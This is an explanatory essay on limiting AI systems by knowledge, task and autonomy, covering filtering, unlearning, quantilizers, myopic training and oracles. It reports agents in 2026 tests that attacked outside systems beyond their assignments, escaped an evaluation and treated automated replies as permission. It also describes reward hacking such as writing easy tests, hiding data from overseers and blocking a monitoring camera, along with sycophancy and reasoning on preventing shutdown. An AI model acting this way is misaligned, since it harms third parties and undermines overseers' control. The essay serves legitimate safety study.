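The fourth step is less of a weakness than it looks. Articles on medicine or chemistry contain plenty of biology, but once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a separate model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

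In the Wikipedia experiment, confinement removed more biology knowledge than either a filter that discarded only biology articles or a stricter one that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It did less damage to knowledge of those neighboring subjects than the stricter filter did, but the model needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

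*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When the model trained on virology, the virology module always learned, while the shared network learned only half the time. The developer can then switch each module on or off for each user, so a vaccine laboratory could have virology while the public has none of the four. The four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run.

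Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion weights, and the results stayed close to those of filtering. Their method did better than filtering when they removed half of the labels. They measured how much of a subject remained by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted text on the subject equally well. That point was 60% of the way through training for their method and 85% for filtering.

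Much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which a model keeps when it loses the module. A model measured at 60% of the way to full knowledge of virology may therefore know less about the subject than that figure suggests. The measure doesn't show whether the model would fail an expert's exam, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may not give a complete picture. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

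### Unlearning, and the cost of relearning

Unlearning starts with a trained model that knows the subject. One common method, RMU, trains the model further until its internal response to text on the subject is close to random, while trying to keep its response to other text the same. Unlearning is attractive because the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining, by far the most expensive step.

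Unlearning doesn't last. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently reversed the effects of earlier unlearning methods. In their own experiments, even further training on unrelated text quickly weakened the unlearning. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge. Filtered models didn't have this problem, probably because unlearning hides knowledge but leaves most of it in the weights, while a filtered model would have to learn the subject for the first time.

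Several experiments measured how much additional training on the missing subject a model needed to recover it, and compared that amount with what a model needed after unlearning.

| Experiment | Method | Subject removed | Training needed, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | Biological threats (proxy) | More than 10 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford | Document filtering | Medicine | 1.5 times as much |
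| Rathi and Radford | Token filtering with placeholders | Medicine | 13 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | Strict document filtering | Biology | 7 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | Confinement | Biology | 7 times as much |

The two figures at the top are very different, although both are for document filtering. The experiments used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. They don't establish "ten times more durable than unlearning" as a general property of filtered models.

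The absolute amounts of training are also modest. Relearning took about 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, compared with 13 million after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, which they admit is not very much. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands for little extra money. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. If they're right, a domain bound is strongest where expert text is scarce, but they say it is poorly understood how the effort of collecting such text relates to its effect.

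Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available for such models. Durability also matters when a company keeps its model private, because the inability arguments of the previous section require evidence that a system lacks an ability and isn't merely hiding it. If a model is slow to relearn a subject, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability.

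### Missing facts and missing abilities

A model trained on data filtered to exclude a subject can still answer questions about that subject when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did poorly from memory but did well when the relevant abstract came with the question.

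Filtering can remove a subject from a model's knowledge without removing the model's ability to understand it. A model that can read a paper, follow its reasoning and do the calculations needs only the paper, which an agent with a web browser may be able to find. Unlearning has an advantage because the method that O'Brien and colleagues tested also kept models from using the abstract. They got the best overall results by combining it with filtering, although no combination withstood every attack.

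O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find a dangerous passage, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little risk. That seems right for a single fact on a public page. It is less convincing when the person can find forty papers but can't understand them without help.

Rathi and Radford have a better argument for filtering when someone can supply the missing documents. A model that doesn't know a subject has to work through those documents step by step, which gives a monitoring system much more to detect than a short answer from memory would. Filtering can therefore make monitoring more effective even when it can't prevent misuse alone. A company could also give trusted researchers a filtered model with a database of the missing material, and give everyone else only the model.

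Filtering seems to work even less well on tendencies, such as a tendency to write abuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text without toxic and harmful material, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt than ordinary models. Their explanation is that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to write abuse and can assemble it from common words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly describe filtering as more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow or simple behaviors.

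### The entanglement objection

In *Limited AGI*, a wiki entry last updated in 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that developers can choose a general system's abilities one by one. He argues that an artificial general intelligence doesn't have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes. Both abilities come from the same general machinery, so a developer can't simply build one to a lower standard. He is particularly skeptical of proposals to make a system less ambitious by removing its "drive" or "emotion", because they assume that the system has such a part. A developer would need to understand the system's inner workings well to know which limits are easy to impose.

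The filtering experiments seem to refute this. Rathi and Radford produced models that were very poor at medicine and normal at almost everything else, and Roland and colleagues built something very close to a module for each subject. Yudkowsky wrote before modern language models existed and didn't anticipate that a developer could create the modules by controlling what each part of the network learns.

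But his objection is about thinking, and these experiments mostly removed facts. A model without its virology module has lost what is specific to virology but kept the general abilities it would use to reason about a virus. Roland and colleagues accept a weaker version of his objection, writing that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from useful ones when they overlap substantially.

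Hacking is probably the clearest case of a subject that is hard to keep from a general system. Finding a security flaw, like fixing an ordinary bug, requires understanding what the code does and noticing where that differs from what its author intended. A model that gets better at programming, reasoning and long tasks is therefore likely to get better at hacking, even if nobody trains it to hack. Removing every hacking manual from its training data would deprive it of known techniques and vocabulary, but it could still read code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless.

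The cybersecurity module in Roland and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question. They trained it on research papers about security but kept ordinary code in the training data for the shared part of the network. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting security papers. They didn't test whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in software, and such a test might not have been informative with models of that size.

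The ability profiles in the first section provide some evidence on both sides. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities, as one would expect if the abilities share a common source. It scored the same on the other three, including memory storage, so general progress doesn't raise every ability equally.

This unevenness is weaker evidence for domain bounds than it may appear. Two models are far too few to establish how abilities correlate. The ten abilities are also broad faculties, and a system that can't form memories is very different from one that can do everything except virology. Above all, nobody chose the gaps, so they show that a general system can be much worse at some things than at others, but not that a developer can decide which.

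AlphaFold is an even more extreme case of uneven ability. It shows that a system can be highly skilled in one field without general intelligence, which is good news for anyone who wants the benefits of AI without building general systems. But it provides no evidence that a domain bound is possible, because that would require a system with general intelligence that lacks skill in one field.

The objection is therefore stronger in some fields than in others. Where success depends on specialized facts that few documents contain, as in parts of virology, removing those documents can make a real difference. Where success depends on general skills applied to a new target, as it largely does in hacking, a developer may have to make the system worse at useful work to make it safe. Most dangerous projects require both specialized facts and general skills. Rathi and Radford also note that their classifier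 detects text *about* a subject, while the text that most improves a model's performance in that subject may be about something else.

Yudkowsky mentions another obstacle, largely unrelated to network design: greater knowledge and skill are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals will often have a reason to acquire what its developer left out. Even an agent with no hostile aims might look up security techniques because it needs them to fix a hospital's software.

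### When narrow training has broad effects

Limiting a system's domain relies on the assumption that a change to one subject mostly affects only that subject. Research on emergent misalignment shows that this assumption can fail badly for behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved models on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

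*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment for this result, in which the training examples contained the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehavior disappeared. Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed, so the code alone can't have caused the misbehavior.

This suggests that the model learns from the examples what kind of author to imitate. A programmer who hands over dangerous code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and such a person would also give bad advice about money and relationships. A teacher who writes the same code for a class need not be either. The alternative explanation is that training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of these also affect unrelated behavior.

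*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the two explanations on a model with 14 billion weights. Before any narrow training, the model already had a set of internal directions associated with a kind of character. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to up to 45.4%. These results favor the first explanation, but they come from a single model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

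The effect also occurs outside code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a model with 70 billion weights on examples of risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and made it less honest on a separate test. Harmless training data can have broad effects too. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds, and then behaved in general as if it were living in that century.

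The percentages deserve some caution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2025 result in which 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the rate can also shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and it doesn't distinguish a malicious model from one that has become less competent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. The basic effect has nevertheless appeared in models of many families and sizes.

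None of these experiments removed a subject, so they don't show that filtering out virology would change a model's character. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a general model for one kind of work. Suppose a lender trains a model to sell loans using its past sales calls, and some of the salespeople misled their customers. The model may learn to mislead people on other subjects too, including an employee who asks about a medicine or a safety rule. The lender won't discover this if it tests the model only on loans.

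## Limiting the task: does a finite goal produce limited behaviour?

A system that knows how to hack might still be safe if its job is so small that it has no reason to hack anything. This is the idea behind a task bound. Filling one order is a bounded task, but making as much money as possible is unbounded because more effort can always bring in more money.

A small goal doesn't guarantee a small effort, since an agent can do a great deal to make sure it succeeds. Theorists have proposed decision rules and training methods to prevent this. Some come with proofs, but the proofs depend on assumptions that real systems don't meet. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organizations while working on tasks as small as finding one hidden piece of text.

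### Yudkowsky's case for small tasks

Yudkowsky describes his version of the idea in *Task-directed AGI*, a page in Arbital's AI safety wiki, for which he was the main writer. A task-directed AGI follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can carry out with bounded effort. Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

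Yudkowsky gives four reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe:

- It can ask its user questions before and during a task, provided it notices that something is unclear.
- It needs only enough power for its tasks, so developers could limit its abilities. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Each task ends, after affecting a limited region of space for a limited time.
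- People have to describe only how to do one task safely. It is hard to specify "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients, but probably easier than specifying everything people value.

Even so, he isn't very optimistic. The entry describes the change as a possible step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that users would be tempted to abuse a genie for as long as they had it.

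A comment on Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* points out that people who hear "task AI" tend to assume that the system can't act on its own. Yudkowsky's genie may act without supervision throughout a task, so limiting a system's task doesn't necessarily limit its autonomy.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, argued with Yudkowsky at length below the entry. He thought that relying on people for each short-term goal would add little safety and take a great deal of human effort. A genie needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision. If that person needs advice from other AI systems, and those systems also need people to direct them, the human effort could grow exponentially.

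Christiano supported this with a thought experiment about a genie that is safe when people supervise it. He imagined modifying the genie so that it usually predicts what its user would say and acts on the prediction, consulting the user only occasionally. He argued that this "pseudo-genie" would cause a catastrophe only if the original would have caused one too, or if it made a bad prediction. He thought the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. An AI doesn't need a full understanding of human values to predict that its user won't order it to kill him.

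Yudkowsky agreed that the conversion would probably work for a genie that could reliably predict its user's orders. But he doubted that the systems worth building would predict people that well at the most critical moments. He thought it would be much easier to get a cautious genie to make a burrito than to get it to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making.

Yudkowsky also worried that reasonable predictions could add up to a disaster. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of orders. A system that predicts no objection will be right 99% of the time. Over 100 independent rounds, a real user would have about a 63% chance of objecting at least once, but the predicted user would never object. He expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would detect that an objection was overdue.

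Neither persuaded the other, but Christiano's point about cost is hard to dismiss. Part of a genie's safety comes from asking people questions, and a company that wants an agent to work overnight has a reason to automate the answers.

### Why a finite goal can lead to unlimited effort

*Task (AI goal)* uses Disney's sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate the problem. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited in space and time, and its maximum score is 1.

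The broomstick still floods the workshop if it is an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. It can't be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes success very slightly more likely, so it keeps fetching more.

Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence* about an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still can't rule out a counting error, so it might keep inspecting and recounting them indefinitely, or build more computers to check its own reasoning.

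Suppose success is worth 1 and a simple plan succeeds with probability 0.99. If an extra step with no downside raises the probability to 0.999, the maximizer prefers to take it, because that adds 0.009 to its expected utility. A further step that raises the probability to 0.9999 adds another 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent never has a reason to stop. One of these steps might be a harmless recount, and another might be to prevent anyone from switching the agent off before the recount is finished.

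Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The thesis also applies to finite goals, since resources and protection from interference make an agent more likely to achieve them.

Penalising the agent for effort would help. If every extra step carried a penalty of 0.001, the agent would take the first one and refuse the second. But the penalty has to cover everything people care about. An agent penalised for using electricity but not for damaging other people's property would still take the second step if that step used no electricity, even if it damaged property.

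A finite goal also makes gambling much less attractive. Suppose the agent could try to seize control of the factory. Success would guarantee its paperclips, but if it failed, it would be switched off with nothing made. If the alternative were a simple plan that works 99% of the time, the agent would try to seize control only if its chance of success were above 99%. An agent with an open-ended goal, for which control of the factory is worth 1,000 times as much as completing the simple plan, would try at any chance above about 0.1%.

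Limiting an agent's task protects well against risky power grabs but poorly against steps that carry no risk for the agent, and a more capable agent will probably find more of those steps. The protection also depends on how easy the task is. If the simple plan works only 20% of the time, the agent will prefer any gamble with better odds.

### Settling for good enough

An agent could instead be a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. If the threshold is a 95% chance of success, the simple plan qualifies, and the agent rates more laborious plans no higher. Arbital tentatively accepts this as a true task.

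However, a satisficer's goal doesn't rule out the laborious plans. It could flood the workshop, because that also makes it certain enough that the cauldron is full. It could even destroy the world after 1 p.m., since its goal covers nothing after that. Bostrom raises the related worry that the first adequate plan a powerful AI thinks of might be extreme. Satisficing also has to govern every part of the system. If one component tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, the agent still has an open-ended goal.

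Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in a 2011 post titled *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If a satisficer can modify itself or build other agents, turning itself into a maximizer is an acceptable plan, because the maximizer would probably exceed the threshold. In the paperclip example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has no reason to prefer the simple plan at 0.99 to a maximizer at 0.9999. "Want" is too strong here, since the agent is indifferent between the two. But if its best ordinary plan reached only 0.9, it would need a better one, and becoming a maximizer is a general-purpose way to reach the threshold.

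One way to break the tie is to make the agent prefer less effort. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, an online post, proposes an AI that spends as little time as possible finding a plan with a 90% chance of collecting 10,080 paperclips. Such an agent wouldn't carry out elaborate self-improvement unless that saved time.

The post acknowledges that the quickest plan might be for the AI to output a copy of itself without the restriction. A commenter asked why the plan that is fastest to find should be the safest, since stealing paperclips from the office next door takes less thought than manufacturing them.

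### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source of behavior, such as a human worker.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Take the best fraction q of the distribution, and choose an action from it at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

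At q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximizer that can choose only actions the trusted source might have taken.

The guarantee concerns harm that the utility function leaves out. Let the cost of an action be any quantity that is never negative, such as damage in dollars. Then:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

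This holds because discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution makes any remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The designer doesn't need to know what the harms are or which actions cause them.

Suppose a manager would choose among 10,000 plans with equal probability. One plan is disastrous, but it has the highest expected utility because the utility function ignores the harm. A maximizer always chooses the disastrous plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random among the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of disaster. With q = 0.1, it chooses among the best 1,000 and the chance falls to 0.1%, compared with 0.01% for the manager.

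The example also shows the rule's main weakness, which is that it limits harm only relative to the base distribution. A hundredfold increase in a small chance of catastrophe could be intolerable. A larger q is safer but less useful. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will find it at most once in 100,000 attempts.

Long tasks make the guarantee much weaker. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive steps separately at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely. Choosing among whole plans avoids this but requires a trustworthy distribution over them. That distribution might also include plans to build maximizers, since some people would build them.

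A developer can approximate a quantilizer by having a language model write 100 answers and picking one at random from the best ten. The model supplies the base distribution, so the guarantee is only as good as the model's ordinary behavior.

### Myopic agents

Another approach is to shorten the period over which an agent maximises reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1.

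The agent maximizes only the reward for the current episode, which ends before the door opens. If the operator asks to leave early, every remaining reward in the episode is zero. The agent can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed, so power outside the room can't increase them.

But the agent might not understand this. It learns a model of the world from experience, and might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that later changes that number. Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs by penalizing world-models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They expect a model of the room alone to need less memory than a model of the room and the outside world.

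Their results depend on these assumptions:

1. The agent gives some initial probability to the true model of its environment, and to the true policy of a human mentor who sometimes chooses actions for it.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions needs more memory than the true model.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information escapes from the room while the door is closed.

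Under the first assumption, they prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that it consults the mentor less and less. In the safety theorem, a world-model is benign if its rewards in an episode don't depend on the outside effects of that episode's actions. As the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

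That is a remarkable result for such a generally intelligent agent, but it applies only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues give informal reasons, but no proof, for expecting the agent to be safe earlier. Their evidence for the second assumption is that, on a set of standard learning problems, successful programs used more memory in larger environments. The agent is also impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

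The theorem doesn't guarantee good answers either. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to give a convincing wrong answer if the operator can't tell that it's wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover the error and try again, which they couldn't do after a takeover.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a more practical form of myopia on real models. They call their method MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn multi-step tricks for getting reward. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how promising the step looks. The model can still make useful preparations, but only those whose value the overseer recognizes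 in advance.

They compared the two methods in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning its reward when the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it kept writing useful ones.
- A language model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from the summary. The reward favored decisions that depended on a sensitive attribute of the applicant. Ordinary training taught the model to hide that information in its summary, and MONA prevented this.
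- An agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched, but earned a reward for every box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

These are small experiments that Farquhar and colleagues designed to make multi-step cheating possible. MONA doesn't prevent a trick that earns its reward in a single step. It also loses good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize, which is a serious drawback if the AI is meant to find strategies people wouldn't think of.

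### Agents that exceeded their assignments

In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. It used supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

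The test involved no live systems. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% rate therefore comes from conditions well suited to provoking the behavior, and ordinary users shouldn't expect a similar rate.

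Unclear instructions don't fully explain the result. Even after AISI rewrote them to specify that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking questions, which was supposed to make Yudkowsky's genie safer, only helps if somebody answers them.

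AISI says the test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, since a model might break fewer rules in general but go further when a task is hard. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent results. OpenAI now cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

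Agents had already done similar things outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers traced the actions to "a few connected behaviors", so they weren't 19 independent events.

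The software developer Simon Willison found the behavior entirely unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled their cyber classifiers. Those conditions made the behavior possible but don't explain why the agents engaged in it. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to complete its exercise, but notes that AISI didn't consider the actions necessary to complete it.

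The best-known case also dates from July, when OpenAI agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. METR investigated and concluded in August that the many agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards on risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

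### Small tasks with no permitted solution

Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of outside organizations during cyber exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find one secret piece of information, called a "flag", on a target machine. Although this goal was clearly finite, individual runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier tests never included an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution in scope.

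Even a task that sounds small isn't finite in Yudkowsky's sense if it has no permitted solution, because no amount of permitted effort completes it. In the earlier calculation, an agent whose simple plan almost never works will accept almost any alternative. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

This suggests that developers could easily improve an agent's behaviour by always giving it a way to report that it can't finish, and by rewarding honest reports of failure during training. These changes wouldn't stop an agent that wrongly believed a forbidden route was allowed.

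### What caused the incidents

The theoretical argument is about agents that maximize a utility function, but current language models don't have an explicit one. After pretraining, developers reinforce behavior that earns high scores. This may produce a collection of habits, such as trying again after a failure, that are strong in some situations and absent in others.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. An agent whose only goal was to find the flag would have ignored those clues unless they affected its chance of finding it.

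But a system doesn't need an explicit utility function to behave as instrumental convergence predicts. In another of the incidents, Mythos 5 tried to obtain money and accounts because they would help with its exercise. Training that rewards models for finishing difficult tasks could teach them to acquire whatever is useful. Anthropic looked for the origin of the behavior in the model's training and found no single cause.

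Several explanations are possible, and the evidence is better at testing some than others.

**Mistaken belief.** Anthropic first suggested that its models had attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation. It later decided this explanation was too generous. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue. A simple mistake therefore can't account for what Mythos 5 did. It may account for more of what an internal research model did, since that model stopped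 as soon as it realized its target was real, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is reassuring, but the finding comes from the company that made the models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. The AISI incident was similar. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes its operators hadn't intended.

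We can't tell from the incidents whether the agents were pursuing their tasks as a maximizer would, had learned to keep trying, or were playing the part of a determined hacker. All three kinds of agent would look for new routes while the task remained unfinished. After succeeding, the maximizer Bostrom describes would go on checking its result and protecting itself from interference, while the other two would probably stop.

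A simulated test also makes it hard to tell whether a model sincerely believes its environment is simulated or just finds that belief convenient. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

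## Limiting autonomy: systems that answer and advise but do not act

The agents in the 2026 incidents could break into real computers because they had internet access and could run programs for hours. An autonomy bound limits these powers. Under the strictest bound, the system only produces answers, and a person decides whether to act on them.

Limiting an AI system to answering and advising removes the most direct way for it to cause harm. It can still cause harm indirectly, because people act on its answers. How dangerous this is depends mainly on whether training rewarded the system for the effects of its answers and on how carefully people check those answers.

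### Oracles, tools and agents that ask first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes oracles and tools as well as genies and sovereigns. An oracle only answers questions, and a tool is software that doesn't pursue goals.

The idea of tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticized the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. LessWrong's *Tool AI* describes his main example, Google Maps, which plans a route with complex algorithms but shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. Karnofsky agreed that agents with general intelligence would be dangerous, but he thought nobody needed to build them. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes his view that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

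The institute's researchers usually imagined an oracle as an agent with its own goal, which people had confined and hoped to control. Such an oracle might choose an answer because of what the reader would do next. A tool in Karnofsky's sense, such as Google Maps, finds the same route whether or not the driver will follow it.

A participant in the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* pointed out that almost any process can be described as having a goal. The goal of Google Maps could be described as making the pixels on a screen show the shortest route. But that goal doesn't depend on anything in the world that leaves those pixels unchanged. Whether a system's goal is limited in this way is probably a better test of a safe tool than whether it has a goal.

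Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a tool AI would be hard to build and that AGI wouldn't obviously take that form. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that companies have since chosen to build agents, partly because customers and investors want them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools economically.

Many agents now have a weaker bound on their autonomy. They can act, but a person must approve each action first, so they are closer to genies than to oracles. Such an agent might decide that it should delete a folder, then wait for its user to agree.

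### Answers chosen for their effect on the reader

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to invest his savings in a friend's restaurant. The chatbot could tell him accurately that he will probably lose the money, or it could flatter him by praising his judgment. If 60% of users approve of accurate answers and 80% approve of flattering ones, a developer who trains the chatbot on user ratings will make it more flattering.

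A chatbot can learn to give the answers that earn approval without having a plan or a wish to deceive anyone. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs or plans. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites sycophancy as a present-day example of misalignment.

The example assumes that training rewards the reader's reaction, which is true of many current chatbots. It doesn't show that a chatbot will manipulate people toward a distant goal, because that would require a reward that depends on later events. An oracle might have such an incentive if it were rewarded for how many questions it answered correctly over a year. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions that it could then benefit from persuading users to ask easy and useless questions. Myopic training would remove that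 incentive, but not the incentive to flatter, because flattery is rewarded immediately.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle can also earn a high score by influencing the event it predicts. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month, and publishes the answer. If the answer is 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the answer is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Either answer would be accurate once published.

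A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. A lower score is better. When the announced probability *p* is accurate, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*):

- Announcing 10% gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- Announcing 99% gives an expected score of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

An oracle that minimizes this score would announce 99% and cause the bank run, even without a goal of harming the bank, because the score is lower when the outcome is more certain.

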